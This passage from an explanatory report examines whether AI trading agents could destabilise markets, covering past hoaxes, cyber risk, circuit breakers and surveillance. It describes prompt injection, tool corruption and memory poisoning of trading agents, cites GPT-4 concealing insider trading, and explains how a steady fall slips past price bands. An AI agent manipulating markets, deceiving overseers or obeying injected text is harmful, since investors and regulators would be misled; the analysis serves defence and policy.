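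The Bank's position has shifted since, at least in tone. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee said autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech on November 11, 2026, which the Bank lists as *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the committee warned about agents that react to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

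These are warnings about what could happen. The planning study comes closest to supporting the stress argument, because its speculators profit from instability they create. But they create it from scratch among trend followers. Nobody seems to have shown a program learning, in a market with a realistic order book and forced sellers, that it can profit by pushing a falling price down further.

A reinforcement-learning program would rarely learn to profit from crashes through live trading alone. It needs to earn a reward many times before it favors an action, and a crash like that of 2010 happens perhaps once in several years. It would need to train in a simulator that includes crashes, which a responsible firm would also use to prepare a program for them. An LLM could learn this without the repetition, because its training text includes accounts of traders who made fortunes in crashes.

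Hall proposed training programs to follow regulators' rules, then testing whether they follow the rules for their own sake or only avoid getting caught breaking them. GPT-4's behavior in the insider-trading test suggests that the testing is harder than the training. He also wanted stress tests that look for a hidden incentive to amplify shocks. A firm could start with a simple one by running the same simulated crash with and without its program, to see whether the price falls further when the program takes part and whether the program profits.

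## Could someone use AI agents to crash a market on purpose?

A false story can be enough to move a price, so someone who wants to do that doesn't need to train a program. Four such stories moved US share prices before AI agents had brokerage accounts, and they roughly show how much damage false news can do and how long the damage lasts.

### Four false stories

| | Emulex press release, August 2000 | Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | Pentagon image, May 2023 | Tariff-pause headline, April 2025 |
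|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price move | One company's shares down 59% | Dow Jones index down about 1% | S&P 500 down 0.3% | S&P 500 up over 7%, then nearly all of it lost |
| Duration | 16 minutes down; recovered that afternoon, after a halt | About 3 minutes down; recovered within 7 | About 10 minutes in all | Under half an hour in all |
| Source of the error | A man who had bet against the shares | Hackers who supported Syria's government | Unknown; it first appeared on Facebook | Unknown; apparently a misreading of a TV interview |

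Emulex made parts for computer networks. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, had sold its shares short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The price rose instead, and he lost over $97,000. According to the SEC (2000), he then posed as the company and emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had recently worked. The release announced an SEC investigation, the chief executive's resignation and a restated loss.

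Internet Wire published the fake press release about Emulex at 9:30 a.m. The company's stock began to crash 43 minutes later, when a news service ran a headline based on the release. Within 16 minutes the price fell from $103.94 to $43, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), and the company lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq then halted trading because Emulex had told it that the release was false. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000) reported that Internet Wire had a policy of phoning clients to verify releases, but its spokesman wasn't sure anyone had done so.

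In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a single sentence saying that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Carrier Management (2013) blamed stop-loss orders and trading firms that withdrew their offers to buy, much as in 2010. Some traders also blamed trading algorithms, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* notes that firms keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders can't easily show what part they played.

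The Pentagon image was probably made by an AI image generator, and people have exaggerated its effect on the market. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* puts the loss at $500 billion, but the S&P 500 was worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.3% dip is closer to $100 billion. An analyst quoted in the Deccan Herald thought the dip was small for such alarming news, which suggests that many traders doubted the story or waited for confirmation.

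The tariff headline had the largest effect, though apparently nobody planned it. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced it minute by minute. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Share prices began to climb at 10:09, and at 10:11 an X account with fewer than 700 followers posted that Trump was considering the pause. A much larger account repeated the claim two minutes later, partly because its owner saw the market rising and took that as a sign that the headline was credible. The claim in turn gave people a reason to buy. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had called it fake.

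### What agents would change

The fake Emulex release was public for 43 minutes before the crash, probably because few traders read Internet Wire directly. Agents that scan press releases all day could cut that delay to a few minutes. They could also sell at nearly the same time, which crashed the simulated market described earlier.

Slower agents might prolong a fall instead of deepening it. An agent that checks the news every few hours might find a copy of a story its publisher has already withdrawn, and sell after everyone else has learned the story was wrong.

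AI also makes falsehoods cheaper to produce. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, warns in an article for Temple Law School that inexpensive tools can produce convincing fake documents, recordings and videos of companies and their executives. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reported that a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat spotted the fake because a fence blended into the crowd barriers and there were no other pictures or witnesses. Both clues are less dependable now that software can make many consistent pictures of the same invented event.

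But fakes were already easy to make. Jakob wrote an email and the Syrian hackers wrote a tweet. The harder part was getting a trusted outlet to carry them, and the Pentagon image moved prices only after accounts with large followings shared it. Agents could weaken this barrier if they act on sources that few people would trust. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both tracks where information came from and checks it against other sources before trading.

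Attackers could also target the agents themselves. An LLM reads its owner's instructions and outside text in the same way, so it can mistake a command hidden in a web page for one from its owner. This weakness, called prompt injection, still affects recent models. An attacker might also corrupt the tools an agent uses to get prices and place orders. False information planted in an agent's memory could keep influencing its actions long after the source has disappeared. The error could spread if other agents read what the compromised agent writes or react to its trades. Most of the experiments that Wang and Saxena cite test such attacks on one or a few research systems, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often they would get past a broker's defenses.

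The components that agents share are more worrying than any single agent, because thousands of accounts may depend on one model, news feed or brokerage connection, and an attacker who corrupted it could reach all of them. An accidental crash is unlikely partly because thousands of customers would have to favor the same small company, but an attacker who controlled their accounts wouldn't have to wait for that. Wang and Saxena suggest that compromising a small share of Robinhood's agent accounts could crash a thinly traded stock. That seems plausible, because about 3.5% of the accounts hold as much money as the agents that always crashed their simulated market. Even an attacker who controlled every account would have far too little money to crash the S&P 500 by selling alone.

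### Profit or sabotage?

Someone who attacks for profit has to place a bet, make the price move and cash out before the truth comes out. Jakob did all three, buying back the shares he owed just before the halt at a profit of over $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more shares, and he sold them three days later, making about $186,000 more. His total gain was about a hundredth of 1% of the value Emulex temporarily lost.

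Each of those steps left a record at a broker. The SEC filed its complaint six days after the hoax, and a judge later sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison. He also had to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and pay a $102,642 penalty. Manipulators aren't always caught so quickly, as the Sarao case showed, but they need to collect the money, so investigators can look for who profited.

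Profit seekers also have little reason to want a market-wide crash. They need someone to trade with when they cash out, and a trading halt could trap them in a losing position. A quick move in one company's shares suits them better and attracts less attention.

A saboteur, such as a hostile state, doesn't need to bet on the crash or cash out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes charges against two men over a campaign that included the 2013 tweet. The charges cover the hoax and the hacking but no trades. Prosecutors believed both men were in Syria when the charges were announced, and the FBI offered a $100,000 reward for information leading to their arrest.

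Profit seekers are therefore much easier to deter. The threat of prison and repayment matters to someone who wants to spend the money in a country that enforces the law, but has little effect on a hacker whose government approves of the attack. Markets have to defend against saboteurs mainly by making attacks fail or limiting the damage. The two groups overlap, since prosecutors accused one of the Syrian hackers of extorting businesses as well.

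### What limits an attacker?

Large markets are harder to move than single stocks. A false story about one company cut its share price by more than half, while false news in 2013 of an attack on the White House lowered the Dow by 1%. The tariff headline was an exception, moving the S&P 500 seven times as far as the 2013 hoax had moved the Dow, because traders had spent days selling over tariffs and were eager for relief. A saboteur could wait for a day when traders were similarly nervous.

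Bargain hunters also limit what an attacker can do, but only once they know the story is false. Anyone who bought Emulex at $43 more than doubled their money by the close, but too few people dared to buy during the fall to stop it. In all four cases, the price turned around or trading stopped after someone in a position to know denied the story: Emulex, the Associated Press, local officials near the Pentagon, or the White House. These stories were easy to refute. Emulex only had to say that it hadn't written the release, and the local police could see that the Pentagon wasn't on fire. A company facing an anonymous claim of accounting fraud might need weeks to disprove it.

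Exchanges can cancel some trades after a crash, but this does little for people who sold because of a hoax. Cancellation works best for freak prices and accidental orders, and these people meant to sell. A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn in 2000 that SEC rules prohibited cancelling the Emulex trades made before the halt. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from the earlier price, a threshold that would have helped none of the sellers in Emulex's 59% fall.

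Cautious models offer some protection, but even the most cautious one tested on the replayed hoaxes sold every time it saw the Emulex release. The second-source rule that worked in the simulated market can fail in real ones, because a second source may be repeating the first. In April 2025 CNBC put the tariff claim on screen by 10:18, and Reuters repeated it at 10:20, citing CNBC, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. An agent that counted sources would have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters, though none of them had confirmed it.

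Too much caution is also risky. Two days after the false headline, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China. An agent that had learned to ignore such headlines could have missed one of the year's most important announcements.

### Attacks on the systems that markets run on

Regulators are more worried about AI agents that hack than about ones that trade. In June, Breeden called AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks her "most proximate" concern about financial stability, before turning to agents that trade. In an August letter published by the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, its chair, Andrew Bailey, described the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk as the most immediate concern of this kind. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the two warnings are not fully independent.

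The ranking makes sense, because a cyberattack could do damage even if AI agents never placed a trade. Markets depend on exchanges, price feeds, payment systems and clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade get what they are owed. If one of these failed, traders might be unable to sell, value their holdings or pay what they owed. An outage could also make firms stop quoting prices, as the 2016 pause in sterling futures seems to have done, but it could last much longer and have no clear end.

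Concern was already high before the latest AI models. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted over 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (2025) reported that a record share of firms in the Bank's survey late that year named cyberattacks among the biggest risks to the UK financial system. In the first half of 2026, 82% of firms ranked cyberattacks in their top five. These figures cover attacks of every kind, so they don't measure how much AI has added.

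Tests of the models provide more direct evidence. In July the Bank of England reported that recent models had completed both of the harder simulated attacks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, which no earlier model had done. The targets were small company networks with nobody defending them. An exchange would be a much harder target, and the Bank said the tests did not show that AI could reliably break into one. It also warned firms not to count on AI staying this limited. Models that anyone can download may trail the best private ones by only four to eight months, and their safeguards are often easy to remove.

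Defending against AI creates a risk of its own. Firms now use the same models to find flaws in their software, and each flaw needs a fix. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, listed 26 vulnerabilities in its software in May, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. Banks and exchanges have to test and install such fixes much faster than before, and a rushed fix can take a system down. Breeden gave the example of 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, disrupted businesses.

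The Bank considered three scenarios. If defenders keep the advantage, firms face constant patching and occasional outages. If large firms cope but smaller suppliers don't, one compromised or hastily disconnected supplier could disrupt several institutions at once. In the worst case, attackers get powerful models quickly while known flaws accumulate, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and clearing. The Bank gave no probabilities, but the middle scenario seems the hardest to rule out, because it could happen without a great leap in AI if many firms share a weak supplier.

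By November 26, the Bank of England had judged that more sophisticated AI agents and downloadable models were making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of firms in a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber abilities of the most advanced models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Because "moderate or high" is a broad category, the figure is better evidence of widespread concern than of the size of the danger.

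The Bank will include an attack involving advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand and recover from disruption. In an exercise this December, the authorities will rehearse their response to several such incidents at once. Both concern cyberattacks and outages, so neither would show how thousands of trading agents might react if a false story spread while an exchange was down.

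## Would circuit breakers stop a crash driven by AI agents?

If thousands of agents sold on the same false story, every order could pass its broker's checks, leaving the exchange as the last automatic defense. Circuit breakers in the US would probably stop the sharpest crashes. They would help much less if a small company's shares fell steadily for ten minutes, or if the selling came at night. Small stocks and quiet hours are also where today's agents have enough money to move prices.

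### What stops trading

Circuit breakers for the whole US market are triggered when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading in shares and options for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two levels can trigger only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and only once each per day, so after a 7% halt the market won't stop again until the index is down 13%. Rises don't trigger halts, so the false tariff headline of April 2025 could not have caused one however far it pushed the index up.

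These thresholds began as a trial and became permanent with the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Trading in stock-index futures stops at the same three levels during the day, and since October 2020 the CME has capped their overnight moves at 7% in either direction. The CME also still uses very short pauses like the one that interrupted E-mini trading in 2010.

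The rule for single stocks, called limit up-limit down (LULD), sets a band around a reference price, the average price of trades over the last five minutes. The band is 5% either side for companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and for some heavily traded funds, and 10% for almost everything else. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and it doubles for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

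Nobody may trade outside the band. Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $25, so the bottom of its band is $23.75. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, a "limit state" begins, and buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. If they do, or if the sellers cancel, trading continues with a new band. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes and then tries to reopen with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at one price. The exchange can extend the pause if the auction fails.

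The EU and UK have no uniform circuit breaker. Their laws require each trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move, but the venues choose most of the details. They typically pause a stock by switching it to an auction for a few minutes. An order that would trigger a pause in Paris might not trigger one in Stockholm, and there is no Europe-wide halt on all trading when an index falls.

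### How a steady fall avoids the band

The US band moves with the average price, which is a problem when a stock falls steadily. Suppose a large company's shares start at $100 and lose $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. From the fifth minute on, the average equals the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the current price is only $2.50 below the average.

The official reference price lags a little further behind. It changes only once the average has moved by at least 1%, and each new price stays in place for at least 30 seconds, according to the full rules reproduced in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

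| Minutes | Price | Average of last five minutes | Official reference price | Bottom of the 5% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $98 | $99.60 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 4 | $96 | $98.40 | $99.00 | $94.05 |
| 6 | $94 | $96.50 | $97.03 | $92.18 |
| 8 | $92 | $94.50 | $95.10 | $90.34 |
| 10 | $90 | $92.50 | $93.21 | $88.55 |

The shares lose 10% in ten minutes without touching the band. The price is never more than about 3.7% below the reference price, even just before each update, when the reference price is most out of date.

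For a steady fall of r percent a minute, the largest gap is roughly

gap ≈ 2.5 × r + (1 or r ÷ 2, whichever is larger)

A 5% band therefore pauses trading during a steady fall only if the price drops faster than about 1.6% a minute, and a 10% band only if it drops faster than about 3.3%. A small company's shares could fall 3% a minute for ten minutes, losing 26% of their value, without a pause. Heavy selling makes the band even easier to avoid, because the reference price is an average over trades and a burst of trades at low prices pulls it down faster.

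The band catches sudden jumps well, and real prices move in jumps. Accenture could not fall from about $40 to one cent in three minutes today, as it did in 2010. Emulex's 59% fall in 16 minutes averaged more than 5% a minute, so the rule would have paused its shares, probably several times. Agents that decide at different moments over several minutes are more likely to produce a smooth fall, which the band can miss. This is why the pause never started after a fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. The real rule may be slightly more sensitive than their version, since the official band moves in steps and freezes during the 15-second limit state. But they used a 5% band, and most stocks as thinly traded as their simulated one would have a wider 10% band.

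A second limit, measured from a fixed price, would catch a slow fall. Several European venues, including Germany's Xetra, compare each price with both the latest trade and the latest auction. This second limit would also interrupt trading more often when a company's value really has dropped by a third. In the US, only the market-wide halt uses a fixed price, and it requires a fall of at least 7% in the S&P 500, which no small company can cause.

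### Hours and markets without a breaker

US exchanges were due to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already allowed overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading from April to June.

The new overnight sessions run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in New York and have weaker protections than daytime trading. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock has a price band that stays fixed all night. The band runs from 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the latest trade as of 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher one. Trading venues block trades outside the band, but reaching the edge doesn't trigger a pause, so trading can continue there. The listing exchange may halt a stock, but the stock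 then stays halted for the rest of the session because the exchanges expect too few overnight traders for a proper reopening auction.

The band must also be at least $3 wide on each side for any stock that closed at $1 or more. This changes nothing for a $100 stock, but it allows a $10 stock to fall 30% and a $5 stock to fall 60%. A stock that closed at $3 or less has no lower limit. The protection is therefore weakest for the cheapest shares, which often have the fewest buyers at 3 a.m.

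The exchanges used one private venue's data to estimate that the overnight bands would affect about one security a night. This estimate is good evidence for ordinary nights, but not for a night when thousands of agents read the same alarming story. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones by late 2027. The new bands may be narrower, but they could also allow the kind of steady fall that the daytime rule misses.

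Neither band applies from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The exchanges deliberately left the early morning uncovered so that prices could adjust to company results, which often come out then. But during these hours agents have a lot of news to react to and few people to trade with.

Other markets have even less protection. No authority can halt the worldwide trade in currencies, and when sterling futures paused in 2016, most of the market kept trading. Much bond trading goes through dealers who quote a price on request, and in a crisis they may stop answering. Most crypto exchanges trade around the clock with no general duty to stop. In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto exchanges closed out a record $19 billion or more of customers' bets made with borrowed money in about a day. No market-wide rule interrupted the forced selling.

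### How breakers have performed

Pauses in single stocks are routine. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 in the year, or 37 on a typical day, up 22% from 2024. Only 11% of the roughly 97,000 limit states led to a pause. In the rest, traders accepted or cancelled the orders at the edge of the price band within 15 seconds. The roughly 1,000 largest companies had about two pauses a week in total, while the 4,400 or so smaller ones priced above $3 had about 30 a day. These numbers show that the rule works mechanically in the stocks where agents could matter most, but not whether the pauses helped.

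The rule's hardest test came on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares and hold a basket of other shares. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the prices of its holdings. That morning, nearly half of the holdings listed on the New York Stock Exchange did not open on time, partly because of the exchange's own safeguards, so these totals were unreliable.

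Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds. They attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that normally supply offers. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, so they often interrupted the recovery. ICI, the fund industry's trade group, noted that some pauses came within a minute of a stock opening or reopening.

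The exchanges have since tightened the reopening process. A pause now normally ends only when the listing exchange reports a reopening price, and nobody may trade until a new price band is set. That fixes part of the problem, but a fund is still hard to value while its holdings are paused. An AI market maker would lack the same prices as a conventional one.

The market-wide halt had its first real test under the current thresholds in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

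| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges' review concluded that the halts worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts. The index's loss never reached 13% after trading reopened, which is mildly encouraging, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level that triggered the halt. The market was also reacting to real news that took weeks to absorb, so March 2020 is weak evidence about a crash that starts with a false story. In such a crash, a 15-minute halt could give someone time to deny the story.

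China's circuit breaker failed within four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on January 7, when it reached the second limit within a couple of minutes of the market reopening. The market was open for less than 15 minutes in total that day, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

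The two levels were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. But investors had other worries, including a falling currency, and share prices ended the month down more than a fifth even though the breaker had been suspended. The rule probably made two bad days worse without causing the slump.

### The magnet effect

Selling early for fear of a halt is called the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn toward the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains how such selling could happen even if every investor is rational.

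In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold more shares. Normally the optimists can keep their debts under control by selling a little each time the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and they could lose everything before the market reopens. They therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt begins, which means selling shares to the pessimists at a price the pessimists find attractive.

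Suppose optimists think a share is worth $104 and pessimists think it is worth $90. In normal trading, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth, so if optimists own 90% of the wealth, it is about $102.60. Just before a halt, the price has to drop to about $90 because the pessimists now set it. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would start at $97 and drop by only $7. The breaker therefore does more damage when pessimists hold less of the wealth, a result Chen and colleagues call surprising. Because traders anticipate the drop, prices are lower and more volatile well before the trigger, and the market is more likely to reach it.

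The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found in 2003 that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they approached their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders hurried to trade before the halt on October 27, 1997, when the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading twice. In a laboratory market run by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, people also traded earlier when the market might close, but prices strayed no further from the asset's value than they did without a circuit breaker.

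Abad and Pascual, however, found no such pull on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Berkman and Steenbeek found none in Japanese stock-index futures in Osaka, perhaps because traders who feared a halt there could trade in Singapore instead. In all of these studies, the effect of the limit is hard to separate from the effect of bad news, which is usually what brings a price near its limit and can also speed up selling.

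The magnet effect may depend on how much a halt would hurt the trader. A five-minute auction does little harm to most people, while a market that closes for the day can ruin someone with a loan to repay. The US single-stock pause should therefore have little magnet effect, and its moving price band also makes the trigger hard to predict. The 20% market-wide level is the most likely to have one, but it has never been triggered.

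### Would agents make it stronger?

AI agents would have learned about these rules and the Chinese episode from their training text, but that alone isn't a reason to sell early. An agent that takes four minutes to reach a decision loses little in a five-minute pause. The model of Chen and colleagues depends on borrowed money, and most small investors' agents trade with their owners' own money. Hedge-fund agents with large loans would be a more serious concern.

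Selling ahead of a halt also requires predicting what other traders will do. LLMs mostly failed to do this in the Federal Reserve economists' herding experiment, so an ordinary LLM agent might not rush to sell as a halt approached. To learn to sell early, a reinforcement-learning trader would need a simulator that includes halts, because the US has had only four market-wide halts under the current rules.

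If agents did learn to sell early, their similarity would make the problem worse. Suppose thousands of copies of one model all plan to sell when the index is down 6%, before trading halts at 7%. The selloff would then start at 6%, so any one agent would do best to sell at 5.9%. The next version of the model might learn to sell earlier still.

Nobody seems to have tested whether LLMs sell more often when they are told how close the next trading halt is. Researchers could do this at little expense by repeating Wang and Saxena's trading prompts with one extra sentence giving the distance to the halt.

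Agents could also change what happens during a halt. Five minutes is long enough for every agent on a four-minute cycle to decide again. NYSE keeps accepting orders for the reopening auction during a market-wide halt, so sales that agents would have spread over several minutes could arrive in one batch. Buyers would have the same time to gather, however.

Whether a circuit breaker works depends on whether the agents use the pause to check the news that moved prices. A five-minute pause would have lasted through most of the Associated Press hoax of 2013. In April 2025, the denial of the tariff rumor came 22 minutes after the first post, so after such a pause most agents would have resumed trading while other traders still believed the rumor.

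### A halt for AI agents alone

In June, Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide halt for faulty AI models, more as a research question than a proposal. She listed it, along with building public policy goals into agents' objectives, among the possible remedies the Bank of England could explore in simulations it is developing with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. She didn't specify what would trigger a halt, who would operate it, or whether people would also have to stop trading.

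The parties that might operate such a halt each see only part of the market.

| Who could stop agents | What they can see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A broker | Which of its own accounts belong to agents | Agents at other brokers, and agents using ordinary accounts |
| An exchange | All orders and prices in its own market | Often, whether an agent sent an order |
| An AI company | Requests to its own models | Its customers' positions, and orders already in the market |
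| A regulator | Very little in real time | The crash itself, if it lasts ten minutes |

AI companies have no duty to keep markets orderly, but a company whose model runs in accounts at many brokers is the only party that could stop all those agents at once. It could also stop them by accident. If a popular model's service failed during a market fall, thousands of portfolios would be left unmanaged while their waiting orders stayed in the book.

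Deciding what should trigger the halt is harder than deciding who should operate it. A halt meant for crashes caused by faulty AI needs someone to establish the cause while prices are falling. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash. A workable trigger would have to use something visible within seconds, such as the speed of the fall or a surge in agents' selling. It would then stop agents during any crash, including those they did not cause.

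Price signals also produce false alarms. Wang and Saxena's order freeze triggered in calm hours, and raising its threshold from three to five times the normal price variation reduced false halts for 400 Gemini agents only from 2.4 to 1.5 an hour. That rate is still far too high for a market-wide halt, though a single broker could tolerate it more easily.

Halting the agents would also stop any that were buying. This did no harm in the simulated market, where freezing 400 Gemini agents, which buy some dips, reduced the outside crash from 10.8% to 9.2%. But that market never ran short of other buyers. If real market makers and bargain hunters also come to rely on AI agents, a halt could empty the order book while people trading by hand are still trying to sell. As agents do more of the trading, halting only the agents becomes more like halting the whole market, but without the auction that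 lets it reopen in an orderly way.

The US has already tried restricting one kind of trading. From 1990, the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A limited the use of computer programs to trade between shares and index futures whenever the Dow Jones index moved more than a set amount in a day. In a falling market, traders using these programs could sell a share only at a price that would not push it lower. The exchange dropped the rule in 2007 because it had decided that the rule no longer did much to control volatility.

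A version for AI agents could copy the best part of that design by slowing their sales but not their purchases. This would work only if exchanges could tell which orders came from agents, and anyone in a hurry to sell would have good reason to hide that an agent placed the order.

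## Could surveillance detect misconduct by AI agents, and could anyone be held liable?

US stock orders have no field that would show an AI agent placed them. The exchanges and regulators who look for misconduct see accounts, prices, quantities and times. This data can reveal some kinds of manipulation, but it gives little evidence of why a program acted, and US cases often depend on the reason for a trader's actions.

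### How surveillance works

Exchanges use software that compares orders with known patterns of cheating. For example, a trader who wants to buy 500 shares cheaply might offer 10,000 for sale slightly above the market price. Other traders expect the price to drop and lower their own offers. The trader then buys the 500 shares two cents cheaper and cancels the 10,000-share offer. The software raises an alert when an account does this repeatedly, and an analyst decides whether to investigate. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, for honest reasons, so an alert alone doesn't prove misconduct.

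Brokers watch their own customers too. In the EU and UK, they must promptly report suspicious orders to the regulator, even if the orders never led to a trade. US brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury, normally within 30 days of spotting a problem.

An agent that spoofed the way Sarao did would probably trigger the same alerts, because the pattern would show in its orders. Programs that learned to profit by trading cautiously would trigger no alerts, since each of their orders looks ordinary.

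### A record of every order

An exchange can't, on its own, catch a trader who places misleading orders there and buys somewhere else. The US built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to close that gap. The SEC proposed it on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the flash crash (*Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*), but exchanges and brokers didn't finish building it until 2024.

The trail follows each stock and option order from the customer to the exchange, including changes and cancellations, and links the steps into one history. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). A code for each customer lets regulators follow that customer's trading across several brokers. Records of cancellations are essential for spoofing cases, but the older system for requesting records from brokers covers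 only completed trades. The trail excludes futures, so it wouldn't cover the market where the 2010 crash began.

The trail is also too slow to stop a crash, though it can help explain one afterward. If prices crashed at 2:45 on a Monday afternoon, regulators would get the raw records by 8 a.m. on Wednesday and a corrected, linked version four days after that. *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that the exchanges' company for running the trail calls it a historical record rather than a real-time system.

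Cost has shaped what the trail keeps. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, partly because the SEC has relaxed the requirements:

- The trail no longer has to collect customers' names, addresses and years of birth. An investigator who finds a suspicious customer code has to ask brokers who is behind it.
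- The exchanges may delete records older than three years. Under that rule, records from May 2010 could have been gone by May 2013, almost two years before US authorities charged Sarao.

The SEC has also acknowledged that a foreign customer with several government IDs might receive several codes, which would make someone trading from London, as Sarao did, harder to track.

Who pays for the audit trail is still unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the previous funding arrangement because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A two-year replacement splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange and the two brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed running the trail itself with money from Congress, and comments are due by January 25, 2027 (Legis1's *SEC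 Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)).

The proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds. That tolerance is tight enough for LLM agents, but it is at least 5,000 times as long as a typical race between fast algorithms, so brokers' records often couldn't show which firm acted first in such a race.

### Which model made the decision?

US firms must report order terms such as the price, the size and any special handling instructions, but not the algorithm or model that chose them. Futures orders on the CME carry a mark that shows whether a person or an automated system entered them, but the mark doesn't distinguish an LLM agent from a program that splits up orders by fixed rules.

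The EU goes further by requiring investment firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Firms must give each algorithm its own code, use that code consistently and never reassign it. Trading venues keep these codes with their order records for at least five years. The UK kept this system after leaving the EU.

A regulator can use the code to find everything that one algorithm did and ask the firm about it. But the firm chooses the code, and the regulator can't tell from it whether the algorithm contains an LLM, let alone which one. The rule also covers only decisions made inside the investment firm. If a retail customer's own agent sends an order through a broker, the record attributes the decision to the customer.

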